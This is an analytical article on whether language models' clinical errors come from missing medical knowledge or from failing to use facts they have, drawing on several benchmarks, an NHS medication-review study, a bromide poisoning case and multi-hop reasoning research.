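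The eight models detected between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations and followed between 21.8% and 63.2%. Tan and colleagues also used an automatic filter to select 6,632 safety-critical recommendations, where a mistake or delay could cause severe harm, permanent disability or death within hours to days. Every model detected a larger share of these than of the full set, but followed a smaller share.

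GPT-5 detected 86.87% of the safety-critical recommendations and followed 61.25%. That is about 5,761 detected and 4,062 followed, with 871 not detected and 2,570 not followed. The totals allow two extremes:

- GPT-5 followed none of the 871 recommendations it failed to detect. All 4,062 that it followed were then among the 5,761 it detected, which leaves 1,699 detected but not followed, or 25.6% of the total.
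- GPT-5 followed all 871. Only 3,191 of those it followed were then among the ones it detected, which leaves 2,570 detected but not followed, or 38.8%.

Only item-level data can say where in this range the figure lies. Even at the lower extreme, GPT-5 had detected about 66% of the recommendations that it did not follow. The same calculation for some of the other models gives higher ranges:

| Model | Detected | Followed | Detected but not followed |
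|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.87% | 61.25% | 25.6–38.8% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 78.04% | 47.57% | 30.5–52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.60% | 48.67% | 44.9–51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.56% | 39.37% | 50.2–60.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.57% | 16.66% | 65.9–82.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 has the narrowest range because it detected nearly all the recommendations, which left few undetected ones that could have been followed. Item-by-item counts avoid the problem. For example, the oncology study *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) counts the items where a model's reasoning contains the correct next step but its decision is not correct.

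The main objection to CPGBench is that detection doesn't require a model to recall anything. The recommendation is already in the conversation, and a careful reader with no medical training could often pick it out. GPT-5's detection score of 86.87% therefore doesn't estimate how many recommendations it could produce when asked. GPT-5 named the right guideline for only 27.67% of the safety-critical recommendations, but that doesn't measure recall of the recommendations either, since a doctor can know what to do without remembering the document's title.

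Failing to detect a recommendation also doesn't show ignorance, because the model was given the text. GPT-4o detected slightly more of the safety-critical recommendations than GPT-5 but followed far fewer. Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 is better at applying what it knows. GPT-5 may also have been more selective about what to list, in which case its detection score would be a poor measure of its knowledge.

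The adherence test, by contrast, was harder than it needed to be, because the judge looked for one expected action in one reply. A model could lose the point by asking a sensible question first or recommending a good alternative. Clinicians reviewed 1,500 of the conversations and found nearly all the shortened versions at least partly suitable as a lead-in to the expected recommendation, but a suitable lead-in can have more than one good reply.

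The judge made mistakes in both directions. It gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning immunotherapy generally when the guideline recommended a particular drug, tebentafusp. When human reviewers thought a reply partly matched the recommendation, the judge scored it as a failure 56.8% of the time. The judge and human reviewers otherwise agreed fairly well, so these mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference between detection and adherence. Still, the range for GPT-5 describes recommendations it identified in one task and left out in another, which is not the same as safety facts it knew and ignored.

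In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 319 multiple-choice questions on guideline recommendations. Every system got at least 311 right. They did much worse on 852 short cases that stated a clinical question and supplied the information needed to answer it, earning between 29.2% and 65.8% of the available points. On 365 laboratory reports, where they had to identify the clinical problem themselves, they earned between 18.2% and 44.7%.

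The last two tasks correspond to what Zhao and colleagues call evidence application and evidence activation. Application is using a rule when the question is explicit, while activation also requires noticing a problem to which the rule applies. The students who solved the tumour puzzle only after a hint could apply the story about the general but had not noticed on their own that it was relevant.

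The near-perfect guideline scores make it less likely that the low scores on cases are due to missing knowledge. But the three sets of questions cover different medical content, so they don't form pairs, and the arithmetic used for CPGBench doesn't apply. A system could answer all 319 guideline questions correctly and still not know the rules that the cases required.

The marking scheme also lowered the case scores. On the laboratory reports, systems earned 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16.5% of the points for matching it to evidence. To earn the matching points, a response had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts didn't ask for sources. The systems earned 36.6% of the points for applying the rules but only 16% of those for recommendations. No physicians took the test, so it isn't clear what a good score would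 be.

### Supplying the facts

A researcher can put a fact in the prompt instead of asking the model for it. If the model then makes the right decision, it probably failed earlier because it didn't have the fact available. If it still fails, the problem is in how it uses the fact.

Mohan and Karaletsos (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, made this comparison with questions about how drugs work. A drug's mechanism is a chain of effects. For example, the drug changes the activity of a protein, which changes a process in the body, which relieves the disease. Mohan and Karaletsos took such chains from a database and added, removed or reversed one link. They then asked models whether the drug could treat the disease in patients with that change. Because the changes were invented, a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

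One question concerns ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that normally reduces the activity of a bacterial protein called PBP2. In the imagined patients it increases that activity, so it should not work or might make the infection worse. Although the prompt included this altered fact, the o4-mini model did not draw that conclusion and reasoned that these patients might need a higher concentration of the drug.

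In the open-world version of the test, the prompt describes only the change, and the model has to recall the rest of the chain. In the closed-world version, the prompt includes the chain.

| Model | Must recall the chain | Chain supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 63% | 92% |
| o3 | 71% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 77% | 94% |

Supplying the chain cut o4-mini's error rate from 24% to 3%. The model could usually reason from the relevant facts when it was given them, so most of its errors on these questions came from not producing those facts on its own. This doesn't show that o4-mini had never learned them, because a chain in the prompt also indicates which facts matter. Mohan and Karaletsos tested direct recall only in GPT-4o, which gave a mechanism for 85% of 1,000 established treatments when the prompt named the disease. They did not match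 those answers with GPT-4o's answers to the altered questions.

Models scored lower when the altered link was in the middle of the chain and did not involve the drug named in the prompt. When such a link was removed, o4-mini answered 23% of the questions correctly from memory and 93% when given the chain. The marking explains some of this difference. The models often answered that the drug was only partly blocked because it had another way of acting on the disease, and sometimes they were right and the database was incomplete. Counting "partly blocked" as correct raises the 23% to 83%. The true figure is probably between the two.

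Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that supplying the facts is not always enough. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, they tested models on 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines, giving each model an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. GPT-5 then judged whether the model's response recognised the change, was clinically correct and included everything that had changed.

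GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, recognised 98.0% of the changes and fully incorporated 77.9%. By the same arithmetic, it recognised a change without fully incorporating it in between 20.1% and 22.1% of its responses. The range is narrow because the model recognised almost every change.

However, an incomplete response can still be good advice if, for instance, it leaves out only a minor qualification. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses, 91.6% were clinically correct, so between 6.4% and 8.4% recognised the change but were clinically wrong. This range is a better guide to dangerous failures than the 20-point gap, and it comes from a recent model that was given the new evidence. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

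Two clinicians also checked 300 responses from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They found that 144 did not fully incorporate the change and 61 of those were clinically incorrect. The sample overrepresented some kinds of change, so these proportions may not hold for the whole set.

### Right answers from the drug's name

Paired questions can overestimate what a model knows about drugs, because a correct answer to the direct question is counted as knowledge even though the model may have guessed it from the drug's name. Many drug names end in a standard syllable or two that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics, so a person or a language model can guess what a drug does without having heard of it.

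*What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used invented names to test how much models depend on these endings. "Dimicillin" isn't a drug, so a model can't have learned anything about it. If the model describes it as an antibiotic, it must have inferred that from the name.

To apply the idea to real drugs, the researchers swapped parts of each name for meaningless syllables. They asked a model either to choose a definition of the drug from four options, one of which was "non-existent drug", or to say whether the drug was effective and appropriate for a given condition. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the expected answer. Here is how the comparison could look for ampicillin, with invented probabilities:

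| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability of the right definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.90 |
| Dimicillin | Invented | Real | 0.80 |
| Ampiglimto | Real | Invented | 0.15 |
| Dimiglimto | Invented | Invented | 0.10 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 over the wholly invented one. The real ending alone raises it by 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 87.5%, of the effect. The real beginning alone accounts for 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or about 6%. The remaining 6% appears only when the real beginning and ending occur together, and only this part suggests knowledge of ampicillin itself. A model with these probabilities would define ampicillin correctly but would do almost as well with an invented name that has the same ending.

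Mo and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten sets of invented syllables for each of 653 drugs. They classed a drug as showing no signal if its real name didn't reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1. Otherwise, they classed it by whichever part of the name contributed most, if that part led by at least 0.1.

One of the models was Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small model from the research institute Ai2, which also publishes its training data. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports results for two kinds of question. With multiple-choice definitions, the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 384 drugs (59%), and its answers for another 120 (18%) appeared to depend mainly on the ending of the drug's name. With questions about effectiveness, the numbers were 334 (51%) and 80 (12%).

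The no-signal result is more convincing for the definitions than for the effectiveness questions. For those 384 drugs, Olmo 3 ranked the right definition first about 24% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On the effectiveness questions, a model that answers yes for every name would also show no signal, whatever it had learned. Meditron3, a medical model, did roughly this. It showed no signal for 474 drugs but gave the expected answer for 91% of them, because it treated nearly any string of letters as a medicine.

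The drugs for which Olmo 3 relied on the ending of the name are a bigger problem for paired questions. It ranked the right definition first for these drugs about 87% of the time, compared with 88% for drugs it seemed to recognise by the whole name. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that it knew both groups equally well.

The model's explanations of its answers did not reveal the difference. In a sample of 70 real drugs that depended on their endings, Olmo 3 chose the right definition for 56 but mentioned the ending in only three of those explanations.

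Guessing from the ending of a drug's name can be useful because, as Ai2 points out, the ending often carries information about the drug's class. It fails when drugs with the same ending work differently. When asked about antazoline, an antihistamine, Olmo 3 described the mechanisms of naphazoline, which narrows blood vessels. In the multiple-choice test, the ending tended to matter more for drugs that appeared less often in the training data.

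Vancomycin's name has the same ending as that of clindamycin, an antibiotic that patients can swallow for a skin infection. A model that knew little about vancomycin beyond its name could correctly call it an antibiotic and then wrongly recommend capsules for a skin infection. If the direct question asked only what kind of drug vancomycin is, a paired test would count this as a failure to use a known fact, even though the model never knew that vancomycin capsules do not treat skin infections. The study did not test this case, but it shows that direct questions that are too easy can inflate *K* and make ignorance look like a failure to use knowledge.

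It is uncertain how far this applies to the strongest models. The full comparison needs a model's exact probabilities, which companies often keep private, so the researchers could run it only on open models, and they ran it on three small ones. In a simpler test, larger models were more likely than small ones to define an invented drug by its ending. This shows that the larger models have learned what the endings mean, but they could also know each real drug well.

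Better direct questions can reduce the problem by asking about a property that distinguishes the drug from others with the same ending, such as how much of it the gut absorbs. The researcher can then ask the same question about an invented drug ending in "-mycin". If the model states just as confidently that the gut barely absorbs the invented drug, its correct answer about vancomycin is no evidence that it knows anything about vancomycin.

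## Unused facts in medication reviews, cancer decisions and a poisoning

Paired questions work because the researcher knows in advance which fact each decision depends on. Real patients' records don't include that information, so someone has to read the model's advice, find what is wrong with it, and work out whether the model lacked a fact or failed to use one.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

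In a medication review, a clinician goes through everything a patient takes and looks for drugs that are dangerous, unnecessary or missing. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave this task to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025. They used real records from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England, where the average adult's file held about 1,000 entries from general practice. For each patient, the model read the diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in date order, listed any problems and proposed what to do. It could not look anything up or ask for more information.

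The study covered 277 patients. The researchers deliberately included many complicated ones, so the results don't show how often the model would fail with an ordinary patient. One clinician with experience in medication safety read each record alongside the model's output and marked both the problems the model listed and the action it proposed.

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 of the 277 patients. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%, but also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who needed no action. It identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and proposed a fully correct action in only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, 130 of its 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct.

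Normand and colleagues then sorted the errors by cause. They found 178 failures in 148 patients:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Stopping a woman's contraceptive pill over a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old who had come off them nine months before |
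| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 | Treating two strengths of one tablet, which together made up the intended dose, as a mistake |
| Wrong facts in otherwise sensible reasoning | 25 | Stating that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contains clopidogrel, a different medicine |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping an antidepressant abruptly |

The researchers classify 25 of the failures as factual errors and the other 153 as contextual. They conclude that the main barrier to using such models in clinics is how the models apply their knowledge. In their view, gpt-oss-120b knew enough medicine to identify relevant safety concerns in every patient who had a problem.

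That conclusion is partly an inference. The model flagged all 206 patients, but noticing that something is wrong with a patient's prescriptions takes less knowledge than identifying every problem correctly. In 28 patients, everything the model listed was correct, but it missed something the clinician found. The researchers didn't test the model separately on the facts involved, so they couldn't tell which errors involved facts it could state.

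Missing knowledge could also explain some of the 153 contextual failures. In nine of the 51 failures in the first row, the model didn't recognise a safety problem, such as a patient taking methotrexate, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, without the folic acid that doctors usually prescribe with it. The researchers attribute the 30 misunderstandings of British healthcare to a gap in the model's basic knowledge. Counting those 30 as missing knowledge would cut the ratio of contextual failures to factual errors from about six to one to just over two to one. But some of the 25 factual errors could involve facts that the model had and didn't use.

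### Gels treated like tablets

The clearest example of a missing fact is Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate. In three patients' reviews, the model variously implied that the drug contained clopidogrel, that it was a calcium channel blocker (a type of blood pressure drug) and that it was an opioid. The model was probably guessing, since it gave three different wrong answers about the same drug. The researchers suggest that automatic look-ups in a drug database could catch such errors.

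The errors about gels are harder to classify. An 82-year-old woman with chronic kidney disease used a 5% ibuprofen gel for muscle and joint pain. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), and NSAIDs can damage the kidneys and stomach. The model recommended stopping the gel immediately because of the risk of acute kidney injury. The clinician disagreed, because the body absorbs far too little of the drug from a gel to cause side effects elsewhere.

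Another patient had a stomach or duodenal ulcer and was taking naproxen, an NSAID, by mouth and using a 10% ibuprofen gel. The model flagged both without distinguishing the naproxen, which posed the real risk, from the gel. A doctor who acted on the warning about the gel would take away a fairly safe painkiller.

As with the vancomycin capsules, these errors depend on how much of the drug reaches the bloodstream. Normand and colleagues class them as gaps in pharmacological knowledge, and they may be right. But by their account, the model flagged the 82-year-old's gel as a topical NSAID, so it had identified the drug as one applied to the skin. It might have been able to state how little ibuprofen gets through the skin and still have produced the usual warning about NSAIDs and kidney disease. Asking the model how much ibuprofen reaches the blood from a gel would help decide between these explanations.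 The model, gpt-oss-120b, is freely available, so anyone could do this without access to the patients' records.

The study also describes a smoker who used an oestrogen gel for menopausal symptoms and had once had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The model stated that the gel might increase her risk of another clot. According to the researchers, oestrogen absorbed through the skin is not associated with a higher risk. The model may have applied a warning about oestrogen tablets to the gel, which would make this the same mistake as the one about ibuprofen. The study classes the gel error as a hallucination, like the false ingredients of Monomil XL, but classes the ibuprofen errors as knowledge gaps. Without asking the model directly, we can't tell whether it lacked the fact about oestrogen gel or didn't apply it.

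### Plans that undo their own reasons

In two other cases, the model's own plan contained the fact it needed. One patient was prone to ulcers and took 200 mg of ibuprofen three times a day. The model recommended stopping the ibuprofen, replacing it with paracetamol and starting omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, to protect against ulcers. The clinician called this illogical, because stopping the ibuprofen would remove the reason for the omeprazole.

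The researchers list this error too as a gap in pharmacological knowledge, but it looks more like an unused fact. The model recommended stopping ibuprofen because it can cause ulcers, then recommended omeprazole without taking into account that the patient would no longer be taking ibuprofen. A doctor could prescribe omeprazole for another reason, such as healing an existing ulcer, but the model's stated reason was protection. The error doesn't fully meet the definition of a missing link, because an unnecessary stomach drug is usually a minor harm, so the fact was not decisive for safety.

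More was at stake for a 27-year-old woman with severe obesity who took a combined contraceptive pill. The model noted that the pill was less effective at her weight and recommended that she stop taking it and then discuss other methods of contraception. This would have left her without contraception in the meantime and raised her risk of pregnancy. There was a case for changing her prescription, because one of the prescribing-safety rules used in the study covers this type of pill in women with a body mass index of 40 or more. But the model's stated reason was that the pill might not prevent pregnancy well enough, which is an argument against stopping it before she had a replacement. This is the closest of the study's published cases to the vancomycin reply.

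### Orders to stop at once

A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation took 10 mg of amitriptyline, an antidepressant, every night. Amitriptyline blocks the chemical messenger acetylcholine, which can worsen both conditions. The model identified this risk and recommended stopping the drug immediately and starting a safer one, such as sertraline. The clinician agreed that she should come off amitriptyline, but over several weeks. Stopping some drugs suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or worsen the patient's condition.

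The published summary of the model's advice doesn't mention withdrawal, so this is not a case of the model stating a fact and then ignoring it. Advice to reduce antidepressants gradually is common in medical writing, and a model of this size has probably learned it, but the study can't confirm that.

The researchers' instructions may have discouraged the model from using the fact. The researchers asked for specific actions that would eliminate a danger rather than reduce it. Their example of a correct answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", and their example of an incorrect answer was to consider a lower dose and monitor heart rate. A model that imitated these examples would tend to write "stop" where a doctor would write "reduce slowly". Normand and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to act decisively may have contributed to the model's overconfidence.

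The only failure that the study rated as potentially severe also involved verapamil. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a condition that makes the heartbeat irregular and often too fast, had recently started taking the drug. The model correctly identified heart failure as a contraindication and told her doctors to stop verapamil immediately. But she was taking it to slow her heart. The clinician wanted her doctors to consider that purpose, look at safer alternatives and talk to a specialist before changing anything. The model had her atrial fibrillation in the record but overlooked it as a reason not to stop the drug abruptly.

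### Facts in the instructions

The study's best evidence of unused facts involves information the researchers put in the prompt, so the model certainly had it. They told the model that doctors commonly write two prescriptions for one drug to reach a dose that a single prescription can't provide. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, but the model treated them as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains. For another patient, who took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of a similar drug, the model recommended a single 6 mg tablet that doesn't exist.

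Mistakes about duplicate prescriptions seem to account for 19 of the 30 misunderstandings of British healthcare. The researchers attribute the misunderstandings to available training texts that rarely describe British prescribing habits. This can't be the whole reason, because the prompt described this one. The model needed further facts, such as which tablet strengths exist, and had to distinguish intentional combinations from real mistakes. But the prompt gave it good reason to doubt that two strengths of one drug were an error.

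The researchers also told the model that preventive drugs don't require action in patients who are very frail or have a limited life expectancy. One record described an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, documented frailty and a 69% mortality risk. She had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model flagged all four as missing and recommended restarting them, although the clinician thought stopping them had been appropriate at this stage of her life.

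Another case required no knowledge of British healthcare. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes wore a glucose sensor, but her general practice had no record of an insulin prescription. The model recommended starting insulin urgently to prevent ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. People with type 1 diabetes can't survive for long without insulin. The model concluded from this fact that she needed insulin, but didn't infer that she must already be getting it. The clinician thought a hospital was supplying it, probably through a pump.

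### How reliable the marking is

Each of these cases describes a single run of the model, and its reviews varied a lot between runs. The researchers ran the model ten times on each patient and had a language model score the results from 0 to 1. On average, a patient's best and worst scores were 0.55 apart. Some of the errors may therefore be lapses that another run would have avoided, but the study doesn't report how often each error recurred.

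The marks are also uncertain because one clinician did all the marking with the model's output on the screen. The clinician agreed with the model on whether a patient needed action 95.7% of the time. The model was less consistent with itself, and the researchers calculated an expected accuracy of only 87.8%. They treat the difference of 7.9 percentage points as a minimum estimate of how much seeing the output influenced the clinician. Another expert might also have judged some cases differently. The clinician disagreed with established prescribing-safety rules for 22 of the 73 patients who met their criteria, but usually found some other problem in those cases.

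The study tested other models too, but its evidence about causes comes from gpt-oss-120b alone. For the others, the researchers reported automatic scores against an answer key built from the clinician's comments on gpt-oss-120b's output, which probably favoured that model. Longer reasoning didn't help gpt-oss-120b on this measure. Its score fell from 0.459 at medium effort to 0.435 at high effort, partly because it raised more false alarms. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, scored 0.239, compared with 0.196 for the general model Gemma 3, so more medical knowledge may have helped a little.

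An experienced clinician also rated how much harm each failure would cause if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. About 48% would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. Only the advice about verapamil was rated worse, and none of the failures seemed likely to cause a death. Normand and colleagues warn that these ratings may reflect the task more than the model's safety, because changes to long-term medicines are usually less dangerous than emergency decisions.

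### Cancer decisions marked by a program

The cancer benchmark in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* has 2,005 items. Of these, 1,586 come from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network in the United States. Each describes a patient at one point in a guideline, and the model has to choose the next step, ask for missing information or direct the patient to a different part of the guideline. The other 419 come from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer, and the model has to name the treatment the patient received. A program that doesn't use a language model marks the answers, so the same answer always gets the same mark.

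Nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 were tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guideline items, getting 37.2% of them fully right. Each model gave its decision and its reasoning in separate fields, which let the program compare them. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning contained the correct next step but the answer was not fully correct. If these percentages apply to the whole benchmark, they amount to about 62 items for the model with the lowest rate and 182 for the one with the highest.

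In most of these cases, the model did not commit to one treatment. When a guideline allowed two or three treatments, a model would often list the correct one in its reasoning and then request more information instead of choosing it. When the choice depended on several biological markers, such as mutations in the tumour's RAS and BRAF genes, a model would identify the important marker but then offer several treatments without choosing between them.

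This is the reverse of the vancomycin error, because these models wrote down a suitable treatment without recommending it. That could delay a patient's care, but it wouldn't give the patient the wrong drug.

A low rate on this measure therefore does not show that a model is safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, 3.1%, because it committed to an answer more readily, often a wrong one. On 20.9% of the guideline items, it either acted when it should have stopped for information or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 did so on 20.6% of the items, and the other seven models did so on 4.2% to 7.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped to request more evidence only four times, compared with 155 times for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

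Even if all these mismatches were real failures to use knowledge, they would explain only a small part of the low scores. Qwen 3.6-Plus had the highest rate, 9.1%, but its answers to about 69% of all items were not fully right. The mismatches make up roughly 13% of its failures and only about 4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. These shares are far below the 86% of failures that the NHS study calls contextual, but the two studies count different things. Normand and colleagues include any error that they didn't trace to a wrong fact, while the cancer benchmark counts only cases where the right step appears in the model's reasoning, so it could miss cases where a model knew the right step but didn't write it down.

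The program can also count too many mismatches, because it matches words. When it checks a model's proposed next step, it accepts a 35% overlap with the guideline's wording. If it searches the reasoning in a similar way, it could credit a model with knowing the answer when the model only mentioned it. For example, a model might list a drug combination as one of four possibilities without any idea which was best, or mention it only to reject it. The program checks for some statements that use the guideline's words but mean the opposite, but this may not exclude answers that the model only listed as options.

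Two cancer specialists checked a sample of the program's marks, which rated each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and agreed with 228 of 245 (93.1%). This supports the overall scores, but it doesn't show that the program was right about what the reasoning contained. The mismatches also include partly correct answers, so some may be close to what a specialist would accept.

In the paper's largest group of items, 920 in total, the guideline allows two or more treatments. The paper first says the model should choose the treatment that suits the patient, but later includes these items among those where the model should ask for more information before acting. If the later description is accurate, a model that listed the options and asked for more information was behaving correctly. The paper also proposes rewarding models for holding back when they should. That might reduce Gemini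 3.1 Pro Preview's premature decisions, but it could make the hesitant models hold back even more.

One of the benchmark's results is closer to the vancomycin error. In 6% of the colorectal cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended at least one drug that the reference answer explicitly ruled out, the highest rate of any model. But we can't tell from this rate how often the model had written down the reason against the drug before recommending it.

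### A poisoning after advice from ChatGPT

No patient received treatment based on the advice in either study, but one man did harm himself after consulting a chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old with no history of psychiatric illness who came to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and becoming more paranoid, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily.

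He had bromism, or bromide poisoning. Doctors in the early twentieth century saw it often, because many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety contained bromide. The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. The hospital's standard test had registered some of the bromide as chloride, so his chloride level seemed high even though he had been trying to avoid chloride.

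The man later explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered after three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

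The doctors didn't have a record of his conversation with ChatGPT. Judging by the dates, they thought he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. The reply also included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. According to Futurism's *Bro Moment*, journalists at 404 Media later got a reply from ChatGPT that included sodium bromide and a request for more context, but no warning about the chemical.

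The doctors' test shows that ChatGPT could suggest bromide without a warning, but not that it recommended eating bromide. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, so the reply could be a reasonable answer to a chemistry question. Whether the replacement is safe depends on how the person intends to use it, and bromide is a dangerous choice for food. The reply correctly said that context matters, but it didn't say which contexts are dangerous. The model should have added that bromide is poisonous to eat regularly, or asked whether the question was about food.

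The reply to the doctors therefore doesn't meet the definition of a missing link, because it contained no fact that ruled out bromide. It also doesn't show whether the model knew that bromide was toxic. The report describes only the general question about replacing chloride. Two questions could have tested this, one asking whether sodium bromide is safe to eat and the other asking what to use instead of table salt in cooking.

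*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded to the case by referring Live Science to terms that tell users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of information. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson also said in 2025 that the company was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice. A general warning of this kind is good advice, but like the statement about context, it doesn't tell anyone that bromide is poisonous.

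Only the original conversation could show what went wrong. If the man told ChatGPT he wanted to change his diet and it still suggested bromide, it failed to use a fact he had supplied. If he asked only about chemistry, it failed to ask about his purpose. The case report says the swap he read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT told him this or the doctors worked it out afterwards. If ChatGPT told him, he had read the fact that should have stopped him and didn't apply it to his own plan.

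## Combining two recalled facts

The NHS study classified a model's errors but could not show what inside the model caused them. One possible cause is that a model can recall each fact it needs but doesn't combine them before it answers. Researchers have mostly studied this with trivia questions, such as ones about a singer's wife, because they have one right answer and need no clinical judgement.

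### Two lookups in one pass

To reason from the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to the correct completion, "Yoko Ono", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call each fact a hop. John Lennon, who connects the two facts but doesn't appear in the prompt, is the bridge entity.

A language model computes each token in a series of layers. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 32. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, called the token's hidden representation, which each layer updates in turn. One part of each layer, called attention, carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Another part works on each token separately and seems to supply many of the facts the model learned in training.

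A model that answers the question in two steps would work roughly like this:

1. In the early layers, the numbers for "Imagine" come to represent John Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the numbers for "is" come to represent Yoko Ono, and the model writes her name.

In a standard network, information passes through the layers only once for each new token. If the network doesn't identify Lennon until layer 20, only the layers above that can retrieve his wife's name, and they may not contain that fact even if earlier layers do. The model would then get the question wrong, although it could correctly answer who performed *Imagine* and who married John Lennon if asked separately.

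Writing out the intermediate answer removes this limit. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the text, so the network can process it from the first layer when it computes the next token.

### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of two-step questions that a model gets wrong, among those for which it gets both single facts right:

gap = (both facts right, two-step question wrong) ÷ (both facts right)

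Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-step questions and recalls both facts for 500 of them. If it gets 150 of those 500 wrong, its gap is 150 ÷ 500, or 30%. The other 500 don't count, because a missing fact could explain any wrong answers to them.

The same model's knowledge-use gap differs from its compositionality gap. Suppose the model also answers 40 of the other 500 questions correctly, perhaps by guessing. It then recalls both facts for 50% of the 1,000 questions but answers only 39% of the 1,000 correctly (350 + 40), so *K* − *U* is 11 percentage points. In the notation for paired questions, the compositionality gap is *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so lucky guesses, which are counted in *c*, don't affect it.

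Press and colleagues reported the gap in 2022, after asking OpenAI's GPT-3 models about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed it in newer models and showed that it extends beyond trivia to a wider range of tasks, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating it into Spanish, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

That paper defines the gap as "the proportion of examples" in which both single answers are right and the combined answer is wrong. This could mean a share of all questions, which would make the gap in the invented example 15% instead of 30%. Anyone comparing gaps from different papers needs to know what each paper divides by.

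### Evidence of a hidden step

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without working through both steps. So much writing mentions *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together that a model could connect them directly. To avoid this problem, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that had often read her name near "United States" could answer correctly without working out the year.

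An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), looked for the hidden step inside the network. It used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for which the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. It first tested whether the network's internal recall of Stevie Wonder was stronger when the prompt referred to him indirectly than when it referred to someone else. It then tested whether strengthening that recall made the model better at using the information it had stored about him.

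For certain types of relation, the researchers found both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, however, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not clearly better at the second. If the same were true of medical facts, a larger model would be more likely to recall the relevant fact about a drug, but not necessarily more likely to use it.

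### Moving a late result to an earlier layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied when each step happens in *Hopping Too Late*. They wrote 82,020 two-step questions using Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer with part of the prompt missing. For example, they removed a question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" when given only "The spouse of Imagine is".

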